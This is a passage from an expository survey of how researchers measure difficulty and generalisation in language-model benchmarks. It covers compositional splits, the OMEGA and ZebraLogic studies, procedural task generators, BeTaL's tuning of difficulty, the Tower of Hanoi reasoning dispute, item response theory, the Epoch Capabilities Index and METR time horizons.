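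An MCD split controls what a network learns from only if the network has no other training data. The 0.7 on CFQ is the distance between the split's training questions and its test questions. Codex was also trained on a large amount of other text and code, which probably contained many English questions and database queries with the "withheld" combinations. As with inductive bias complexity, nobody outside the developer can calculate the divergence between that data and the test set.

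Drozdov and colleagues thought a leak of the test into Codex's training data was unlikely to explain their result, because ordinary prompting did worse than their method and the simpler questions their method creates were new. This is a reasonable argument against memorisation of the test, but it doesn't show that the combinations were new to the model, which the split was supposed to guarantee.

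For this reason, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) consider controlled splits a poor fit for pretrained models in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) proposes an evaluation without a split, in which the model writes out the rules behind a task and is scored on how compositional those rules are.

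Researchers can also keep the split and measure how much further training helps. Pruthi and colleagues did this with Llama3-8B, a pretrained model, on a task from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench that asks what a program will output. Further training helped a lot when it included other programs that computed the same function as the test program, and very little when it didn't. Scrambling the functions' names didn't change this pattern. However, the programs varied in many ways, so shared functions may not fully explain the result.

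### OMEGA: three kinds of distance in mathematics

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the same before-and-after approach for mathematics. Its 40 problem generators cover six areas, from arithmetic to logic puzzles, and each centres on one solution method. The generators supply matched training and test problems for three kinds of generalisation.

| Kind | Example of training | Example of test |
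|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on a more complex case | Count the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of an octagon can form | Do the same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional: two methods learned separately | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative: a familiar method no longer works well | Count the five-letter words that a small stock of letters allows, case by case | Count the words of length n, where it is better to count too many and subtract |

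Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each kind of generalisation. For exploratory generalisation, the training problems came from the two lowest levels of complexity and the test problems from higher levels. Accuracy on the harder logic puzzles rose by 53 points, nearly as much as the 61-point rise on the levels used in training. Accuracy on the harder geometry problems rose by only 8 points, compared with 31 on the training levels.

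On compositional problems, the model learned the separate skills but rarely combined them. Training raised accuracy on rotated polygons by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but raised it by about 6 points or less on most combined problems. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots. The combined problems may also be harder, which would lower the scores of even a model that combines skills well. But in the two settings that gained most (7.5 and 15 points), replacing one of the skills with a related one shrank the gain, so the match between the skills evidently mattered.

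Accuracy on transformative problems mostly stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model was still using the old method, which worked on the simpler variants. In another setting, on the rank of matrices, the model could already solve about 70% of the supposedly unfamiliar problems before this training, and practising the familiar method lowered its accuracy by 30 points.

### Have newer models closed the gaps?

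Later models score higher on OMEGA, but few results separate the three kinds of generalisation. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives overall scores for models of 32 billion parameters, ranging from 38.9 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 53.4 for Olmo 3.1 Think.

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, do report separate results for compositional and transformative problems. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained further on logic puzzles and no mathematics. The share of compositional problems it solved rose from 44% to 60%, and the share of transformative problems rose from 31% to 45%. They count a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts is correct, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Sun and colleagues.

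They also sorted a sample of 100 transformative problems by type, classing 42 as solved by the original model and 34 as unsolvable for every version. That left only 24 that could show any effect of training. The count of 42 is hard to reconcile with the original model's score of 31%, but even as a rough figure it means that most of the test could not measure generalisation. Some problems were too close to what the model already knew, and others were beyond it for reasons the breakdown doesn't identify.

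*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) adds evidence that variety in training helps pretrained models too. A 7-billion-parameter model first learned from 50,000 worked solutions to OMEGA problems. After the same reinforcement learning, it solved 45.4% of held-out problems within 64 attempts when the solutions used varied strategies, and 39.4% when they were similar. The reinforcement learning included other problems from the out-of-distribution pool, so this wasn't a full test of the original gap.

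Failure on a new kind of problem may also depend on how long training lasts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes coding problems that a model couldn't solve even in many attempts. During reinforcement learning, its reward stayed near zero for a long time, and then its accuracy rose abruptly to almost perfect. But the model was training on the same families of problems, whereas OMEGA withholds the transformative problems from training.

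These models are all far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so we can't tell from their scores whether the best systems still have such gaps. Running OMEGA on those systems wouldn't be enough to find out, because its three categories depend on knowing what a model was trained on.

### Longer tasks and the software around a model

Length splits have remained useful longer than most, because a designer can usually make a task longer than anything in a model's further training. But a longer task may also have a new structure, so a length split can confuse the ability to handle length with the ability to handle new structures. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two using the game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree, so they could vary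 its shape separately from its length. Models trained by reinforcement learning handled both more numbers and unfamiliar tree shapes. Among trees of the same depth, though, they continued to struggle with those that had most of the calculation on the right-hand branch.

The distance between a long test and the training data also depends on the harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. One task, finding items in a text, used texts of up to 64,000 tokens in training and up to 4 million in testing. On its own, the model often scored well in training but much worse on long texts. Its scores on long tasks stayed close to its training scores when it ran in a harness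 that stores the text outside the model and lets the model write code to pass pieces of the text to fresh copies of itself.

The harness succeeds because each call gives the model a short piece of text like those in training, and the code that divides up the work can be nearly the same for short and long texts. Drozdov and colleagues had done something similar for CFQ by turning one unfamiliar question into a series of easier ones. A designer who wants to know whether the model itself can handle longer inputs therefore has to keep both the harness and the split fixed, or use tasks that don't divide into familiar pieces.

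## Task generators with difficulty settings

A designer can use a program to lengthen tasks and to change them in many other ways. In procedural generation, a program takes some parameters and a seed (a number that fixes its random choices) and returns a task with a checkable answer. A new seed gives another task of the same kind. A difficulty setting is a parameter that the designer expects to make tasks harder, such as grid size or number of steps.

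### How a generator works

In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) use the number game Countdown as an example. The parameters are how many numbers the player gets, how large they can be, how large the target can be and which operations the player may use. One configuration gives four numbers from 1 to 10 and a target from 20 to 100. Another gives six numbers from 1 to 100 and a target from 100 to 1,000. Checking an answer takes a short calculation in either case.

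A generator also has to avoid tasks without a solution, which it can do by working backwards from a solved state. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) describes a generator that pulls the boxes instead, so reversing the pulls always solves the level. A solver then finds the smallest number of pushes needed to solve each level, and the generator keeps only levels where this number is in a chosen range.

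A system can't rely on memorised answers when the tasks are freshly generated. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used generated puzzles partly because of results on AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while language models did worse, which may mean that the older questions had leaked into the models' training data. But a new seed still produces a task of the same kind, as with the levels of CoinRun.

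### What the parameters control

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) presents 37 generated games on a grid, each with four difficulty levels. Together, the games use most of the common kinds of difficulty setting.

| What changes | Example | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Finding the way through a maze | Maze size |
| Constraints | Colouring linked points so that neighbours differ | Number of points and of colours needed |
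| Solution depth | Opening coloured doors with matching keys | Number of keys, amount of backtracking |
| Branching | Finding out which scrolls work together | Number of scrolls and combinations |
| Hidden information | Reaching a goal despite false readings | Noise level |

These settings overlap, since a larger maze usually has a longer route and more wrong turnings. *GameReplica* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the structure of a game separately from the difficulty of solving it. Structural complexity consists of five counts: types of action, types of moving object, units of state (such as cells on a board), rules for how the game changes, and rules for winning, losing and ending. Solving complexity consists of the length of the shortest solution and the branching factor, which is the average number of legal actions in a position.

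If the shortest solution takes ten moves and each position allows three, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of that length. An eleventh move triples this number, while a fourth option at each of the ten steps raises it to about a million. In GameReplica, a designer can change the solution length and the number of options only indirectly, through the game's structure. Removing filled-in cells from the starting position makes the solution longer, and loosening a constraint allows more actions.

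The benchmark has 25 web games at five levels each. An agent sees only screenshots of the game and can click, type and restart. It has to write a working copy of the game and a list of the rules. The first level is the simplest version of the game, and the second enlarges it and adds a constraint. The third brings the game to standard size with nearly the same rules. The fourth adds a mechanism such as locks and keys, and the fifth enlarges the game again and adds further conditions such as step limits. Qiao and colleagues require complexity to rise overall from the first level to the last, and every new rule to affect play. They also require that an agent can discover every rule by playing, since the task would otherwise be impossible.

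From the first level to the fifth, the scores of the four weakest of six models fell by 33% to 63%. The score of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.8, fell by less than 5%, but the model averaged only 71.6%, so most of its errors had little to do with what the levels vary. Solving complexity may also matter less here than in an ordinary puzzle, since an agent can copy a game without being good at it. The third level mostly adds size and the fourth mostly adds rules, so the levels could help to separate size from novelty, but comparing the first level with the fifth mixes the two.

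### Search space and solver conflicts

A logic puzzle generator allows a closer comparison between the size of a task and the work it takes. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) generates puzzles about a row of houses. Each occupant has a different name, drink, hobby and so on, and the solver must work out who lives where from clues such as "the person who loves cooking is directly left of the person who likes milk".

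The program starts by filling in a random solution and listing every clue that is true of it. It then removes clues one at a time, using a logic solver to check that only one solution remains possible, and stops when it can't remove any more. It is more likely to remove direct clues, such as "the tea drinker lives in House 3", so the puzzles don't become too easy.

With N houses and M attributes, the number of ways to fill the grid is (N!)ᴹ, because each attribute's N values can appear in N! orders. The shape of the grid matters as much as its area. All of the following have 12 cells:

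| Houses | Attributes | Possible grids |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,296 |
| 4 | 3 | 13,824 |
| 6 | 2 | 518,400 |

This count ignores the clues, so a puzzle whose clues reveal almost the whole solution gets the same value as one that requires long chains of assumptions. Lin and colleagues therefore also run Z3, a standard logic solver, 32 times on each puzzle and average the number of conflicts. A conflict occurs when the solver's assumptions lead to a contradiction and it has to backtrack. Puzzles with no conflicts can usually be solved by simple step-by-step deduction.

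The test set has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of 25 grid sizes. The table gives the share of puzzles that models solved, grouped by the number of possible grids.

| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

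Grouping the puzzles by search space ranks them correctly by difficulty for every model, but models start to fail at very different sizes. Most struggled beyond about ten million possible grids or 20 conflicts. Models also wrote more on puzzles with more conflicts. An early version of o1 used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, and its token use levelled off above 30.

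Part of the decline comes from the scoring rule, which counts a puzzle as solved only if every cell is right. Larger grids therefore offer more chances for error, as with the item made up of ten additions. Given 128 attempts at each puzzle, GPT-4o solved 92.9% of the puzzles in the second group at least once, but only 7.0% of those in the group with the largest grids. It could solve most puzzles in the second group, so its failures there on a single attempt reflect unreliability more than inability.

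Like Kt, the conflict count has the weakness that it depends on a reference machine, here the Z3 solver. A model may find a short argument where Z3 backtracks many times, or need a long one where Z3 backtracks little.

### Checking that higher settings are harder

Difficulty settings need to be tested to establish whether they work. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of test and training environments, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) find established methods for checking that environments are correct but too little research on how to evaluate their complexity.

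Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, test difficulty labels by calculating their rank correlation with a group of models' average error rate on each item. When they asked GPT-4o mini to write multiple-choice questions at difficulty levels from 1 to 10, the correlation was only 0.021 for questions modelled on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. Asking the model to rate the finished questions raised it to 0.089. Having the model answer each question several times and counting how often it disagreed with the answer key raised it to 0.415, but this method measures the failure rate on finished questions and can't set their difficulty in advance.

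Agentick's difficulty levels do better. Success fell from each level to the next for all four agents that Berseth used to check them. A level is a set of parameter ranges that the designer chose for each game. Every agent plays the same 25 seeds for each game and level, and a separate pool of 2,000 seeds is available for training.

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | .494 | .332 | .223 | .189 |
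| Network trained from scratch on each game | .606 | .277 | .160 | .104 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | .445 | .259 | .110 | .098 |
| The same model trained on expert moves | .647 | .467 | .369 | .303 |
| Mean | .548 | .334 | .215 | .173 |

The order is convincing as a whole because the agents learned in such different ways. It is less convincing at the top, where Qwen3.5-4B's last drop is 1.2 points over 925 episodes, which may well be chance. Because the scores are means, a higher level could also be no harder in some games, and the labels aren't comparable across games. At the hard level, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored zero on five reasoning games, including graph colouring, yet solved at least 96% of the episodes of the game about combining scrolls. An expert level can't measure anything further where agents already score zero. Berseth did not test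 any developer's flagship model, so the levels may be easier for those.

Each difficulty level changes several parameters at once, which makes a steady decline in performance more likely but obscures which parameters cause it. A designer who wants to know which parameter to increase next needs to vary them separately.

### Why Sokoban resists a single scale

Two natural difficulty settings in Sokoban are board size and the number of boxes. Faro and colleagues note that a small board with more boxes can be harder than a larger board with fewer, which they present as a known feature of the puzzle, not as a measurement. Their own sequence of seven test levels goes from a 9×9 board with two boxes to an 8×8 board with three. More generally, they say that a generator's parameters rarely give a steady measure of difficulty because they interact.

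*Lost in the Grid* could measure how board size and the number of boxes interact. It has 25 levels for each combination of three board sizes and one, two or three boxes, so one can compare board sizes with the number of boxes held constant. Agentick's version of Sokoban, by contrast, increases board size and the number of boxes together.

Data from human players provides better evidence. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) summarises a study in which Jarušek and Pelánek compared several measures against large logs of human play.

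| Measure | Correlation with difficulty for people |
|---|---|
| Number of possible positions | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Pushes in the shortest solution | 0.30 |
| Model of a person wandering through the positions | 0.76 |
| How far the level splits into independent parts | 0.82 |

The two measures at the top of the table resemble ZebraLogic's search space and GameReplica's solution length, and neither predicted difficulty well. Whether a level splits into parts probably matters so much because a person can deal with separate boxes one at a time, even in a large level with a long solution. When boxes block each other, an early push can ruin the level much later. Inductive bias complexity also did not account for this, since it gave an enormous value to a pair of tasks that a system could solve separately.

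The same measures may not predict failure in language models. A longer solution also gives a model more text in which to make an error, so length may matter more for models than for people. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* rates its levels by how many positions a solver examines before finding a solution. Like a count of conflicts, this reflects how much search a puzzle requires, not just the size of the search space.

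### Searching for settings with a chosen success rate

If nobody can tell in advance which settings are hard, a designer can try some and adjust them. Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, give this job to a language model. Their method, BeTaL, needs a generator, a target model to test and a success rate to aim for. Each round has four steps:

1. A designer model reads a description of the generator and proposes parameter values.
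2. The generator produces a small set of tasks with those values.
3. The target model attempts the tasks.
4. The designer model receives a summary of the values tried so far and the resulting success rates, and revises its proposal.

After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the values that came closest to the chosen success rate and uses them to generate a larger set of tasks. Dsouza and colleagues aimed for success rates of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, always with OpenAI's o4-mini as the target model.

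The experiments used three generators. In the arithmetic task, the model finds a sequence of operations that turns one number into another. In the spatial task, it tracks pieces on a board while the pieces and the board move and rotate. The airline task extends τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, with settings such as the number of passengers and bags. The table shows the average gap between the chosen and actual success rates on the final tasks, in percentage points.

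| Method | Arithmetic | Spatial | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeTaL, designer GPT-5 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| BeTaL, designer Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| BeTaL, designer Grok 4 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 10.3 |
| Random search that reuses good values | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5 proposing values without feedback | 28.3 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| Random values | 21.2 | 25.4 | 37.3 |

With GPT-5 as designer, Dsouza and colleagues report average misses of 5.3 to 13.2 points. At the upper end, a benchmark meant for 50% success might come out at 37% or 63%. BeTaL beat random search in all nine comparisons, but the team ran each experiment only three times and the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval around the 5.3-point miss, for example, is plus or minus 12.8 points. The bottom two rows are more informative because they show that GPT-5 without feedback did worse than random values on two of the three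 tasks. Even a strong model couldn't judge from a description how hard a configuration would be.

The generator limits which difficulty targets the loop can reach. The largest misses were at the 25% target for the arithmetic task, because many of its problems have trivial solutions, and at the 90% target for the other two tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 also designed a new set of parameters for the airline task, including how cooperative the customer is. These worked well for the harder targets, but misses on the easier ones reached 24 points, compared with about 16 for the human-designed parameters.

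Difficulty obtained this way is relative to o4-mini. A benchmark tuned to 25% success for that model may be easy for a stronger one, and the designer then has to repeat the search. Dsouza and colleagues also gave the finished tasks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found similar trends. They take this as strong evidence that the tasks measure fundamental abilities rather than the weaknesses of one model.

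The designer model's search for settings that hit the target success rates doesn't distinguish between sources of difficulty. Suppose a model tracks each move on the board correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. Its success rate is then 90% for 2 moves, 74% for 6, 49% for 14 and 25% for 27. The designer model could come close to all four targets by changing only the number of moves, and other models would show the same trend, since they also make occasional errors. To get a test of generalisation, a person still has to choose parameters that change what a system must figure out, and hold constant the ones that only add work.

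### Does a larger setting require harder reasoning?

The best-known dispute about difficulty settings concerns exactly this distinction. Shojaee and colleagues, a team at Apple, gave language models four puzzles and increased the number of pieces, N, while the rules stayed the same:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
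- In checker jumping, N red and N blue pieces in a row swap sides.
- In river crossing, N actors and their N agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of N blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer and collected 25 answers for each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move. On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, mostly while still well under the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models don't develop problem-solving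 abilities that generalise.

The same increase in N affects solution length very differently across the four puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves and checker jumping takes (N + 1)² − 1, so going from N = 5 to N = 10 multiplies the number of moves by 33 in the Tower of Hanoi and by 3.4 in checker jumping. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives linear growth for Blocks World but no single formula for river crossing, where the length also depends on boat size.

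That paper also links the length of a solution to failure through compounding errors, which can make a steady error rate look like a sudden collapse. Suppose a model gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99.9% of the time:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

In this example, the model loses no ability between 8 and 12 disks. The real results, however, don't fit a constant error rate, which would put the first error at about the same move with 10 disks as with 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first error around move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12.

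Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. The collapse still came at roughly the same puzzle size. They find this surprising, since finding a method should take more work than following one. The result is also good evidence that failures on large puzzles come from applying the method rather than finding it, as with the addition of 100-digit numbers. If so, raising the difficulty setting by adding disks makes the task longer but not more novel. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, an interactive benchmark from 2026, rule out levels that only enlarge a mechanic in this way.

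Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger river-crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. They accept that computational complexity can't show which of two puzzles is harder for a model without knowledge of its training data, and they mainly compare different sizes of the same puzzle. Generating new tasks therefore doesn't remove differences in how familiar a model is with each puzzle, particularly when the puzzle is famous.

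### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Critics replied that the test itself caused some of the failures. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) summarises a response by Lawsen and colleagues, who argued that the models mostly ran out of output tokens. A budget of 64,000 tokens leaves about 250 tokens per move with 8 disks, 16 with 12 disks and only 2 with 15, too few to write a move. A model reaches the limit much sooner if it restates the whole sequence at every step, because the text then grows with the square of the number of moves. For 8 disks, it would have to write 32,640 moves in total.

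The limit makes very large puzzles impossible, but it probably doesn't explain the whole collapse. The models mostly stopped well short of it, and Claude made errors before move 50, long before a plain list of moves would have reached the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* also reports that tokens were not the main constraint in its own Tower of Hanoi tests, which allowed 30,000. That allowance was based on answer lengths in the original study, so the test can't rule out that models cut their work short because they expect a full answer not to fit. A much larger allowance would have made the test stronger.

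The other objection, which is simpler and harder to answer, is that some of the river crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people, or if the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the number of places in the boat. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three whenever there were more than three pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more. Failures at those sizes should not count as evidence of a collapse. Failures with three pairs and a boat for two still count, because that puzzle has a solution. The mistake could have been prevented by checking every size with a solver before the test, as the generators for ZebraLogic and *Lost in the Grid* do.

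The original experiments used models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Accuracy collapsed at different puzzle sizes for different models, and reasoning models coped with larger puzzles than ordinary ones, so there is no reason to expect later models to fail at the same N. Tools would matter too, because a few lines of code can print the moves of the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. For a model that can run code, 12 disks are barely harder than 8.

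## Estimating difficulty from the results of people and models

Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi makes the puzzle harder for some systems and barely affects others. A designer can find out which systems are affected by running the test, but failure rates depend on who took it. If weak models solve half of one set of questions and strong models solve half of another, the failure rates are equal even though the second set is harder. Item response theory corrects for this by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

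### Item response theory

The most common version, the two-parameter logistic model, gives the probability P that a test taker answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, P is 50%. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) describes as how well the item separates strong test takers from weak ones. If a is high, P rises steeply as θ passes b. In the simpler Rasch model, every item has the same discrimination.

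Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so a program adjusts both until the predicted probabilities fit the table of right and wrong answers as closely as possible. An item's difficulty is the ability at which models solve it half the time. For example, if models with an ability of −1 solve an item half the time, its difficulty is −1. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged.

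The model also shows how much an item helps to pin down a test taker's ability. This quantity, called information, is a²P(1 − P).

| Ability minus difficulty | P when a = 1 | Information when a = 1 | Information when a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.01 |

With a = 1, an item that matches the test taker's ability gives 0.25 units of information, and one that is three units too easy gives about 0.045. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred matched items give a standard error of 0.2. A hundred items that are three units too easy give 0.47, and it would take about 550 of them to reach 0.2. Items that are too hard give less information in the same way.

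This is why designers set difficulty near the ability of the systems they expect to test. One extra unit of ability raises success on a matched item from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98% on an item three units too easy. By this formula, 50% is the most informative of the success rates that BeTaL aimed for.

High discrimination helps only within a narrow range of ability. An item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as an ordinary one when both match the test taker's ability, but less than a quarter as much when both are three units too easy. A benchmark made only of such items, all at the same difficulty, would separate this year's systems very well but would barely distinguish between next year's. Designers who expect fast progress should probably include items with a range of difficulties.

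### Language models as test takers

Item response theory comes from human testing, where publishers can calibrate items on large samples of people. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of distinct models can be much less precise. To address this, it uses the probability that a model assigns to the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Right-or-wrong scoring gives full marks both to a model that assigns this option 90% and to one that assigns it 40%, just ahead of the alternatives. The probabilities show how close the second model came to answering incorrectly. The method combines both kinds of data because some models have only right-or-wrong records.

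Estimates of discrimination seem especially fragile. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares these estimates for the same questions in different languages. On MGSM, a set of mathematical word problems, the rank correlation between languages averaged 0.10 and ranged from −0.07 for English and Japanese to 0.28 for German and Russian. The average was about the same on MMLU, a broad academic test. The paper concludes that discrimination reflects the wording of an item in a particular language. Estimation error may explain some of this, since noisy estimates correlate poorly even when the true values are stable. Either way, a designer who keeps only the most discriminating items in English can't assume they will discriminate well in Japanese.

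Another assumption is that one number is enough to describe a test taker. Two models with the same θ then have the same predicted chance of success on every item, although one may be better at chemistry and the other at code. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving every model and item a position in a shared space. For a given ability and difficulty, the predicted chance of success is higher when the model and item are closer together. Some of an item's apparent difficulty therefore depends on how it interacts with the particular models in the sample.

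Zhou and colleagues object that the estimates also change whenever researchers add new models to the sample. This is a bigger problem for language models, which are replaced within months, than for people, whose abilities as a population change slowly. The method also can't estimate the difficulty of an item that no person or model has attempted. If every system fails an item, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite, and the designer knows only that the item's difficulty is above the sample's range of ability.

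### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two models often have no benchmark in common, particularly if they came out years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by applying the logistic curve to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is lower when the benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

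Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models can still be compared through the benchmarks they share. Suppose an old model was tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model on the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show how far apart the models are, which also places the easy and hard benchmarks relative to each other. To keep enough overlap, the team left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

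WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, anchors the scale, with its difficulty set to 0 and its slope set to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The published index uses different units, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports index scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

The estimates are least reliable for new and very hard benchmarks, which are the ones that interest designers most. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, because nearly all the scores are on the flat part of the curve, where a small change in score changes the estimate a lot. With a slope of 1, a score of 2% puts the benchmark 3.9 units above the model, and a score of 1% puts it 4.6 units above. The difference of 0.7 units is more than the best models gained in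 a year (0.55).

Using one number for capability works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation. The exceptions suggest some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better. A high position on the index doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two ranked highest on the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for employees.

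The index ranks benchmarks by difficulty, but it doesn't show which items in a benchmark are hard or why. Because its units also mean little on their own, Ho and colleagues compared the models' capabilities with how long people take to do tasks that each model can complete. The fit was good (R² = 0.85), and one more unit of capability corresponded to tasks about 40 times as long. Their formula gives task lengths of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

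### Human time as a scale of difficulty

These times come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates it. The version of the test that they analyse has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Typically about four engineers attempt each task, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes its human time, t. Each model then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

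log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

The horizon is the value of t at which P is 50%. If α is 3, β is 0.5 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 64 minutes, but the model still fails 27% of 16-minute tasks and completes 27% of 256-minute tasks.

As Nguyen and Fithian point out, this is a form of item response theory in which human time replaces an estimated difficulty. That helps designers because a task's difficulty doesn't change when new models come out and is available before any model attempts the task.

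Horizons were about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Human time predicts failure well over the suite's whole range, but unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the systems was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curve also predicted held-out results better than the original. A designer who makes 3-minute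 tasks ten times as long may barely make them harder.

The scale doesn't carry over well to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Models could answer more than half of the questions about hour-long videos, but METR doubted that a time horizon was the right measure there, because a person needs an hour to watch the video even if the question is trivial.

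Long software tasks raise the same doubt to a lesser degree, because the time a task takes depends on the amount of work as well as its difficulty. Zhou and colleagues rate each item's "volume", which is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, and class it as extraneous. METR, by contrast, uses nearly the same quantity as its whole scale of difficulty. A long time horizon is good evidence that a system can keep working without a fatal error, which matters a great deal in practice, but weaker evidence that it can handle something new.

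### Why long tasks are hard to calibrate

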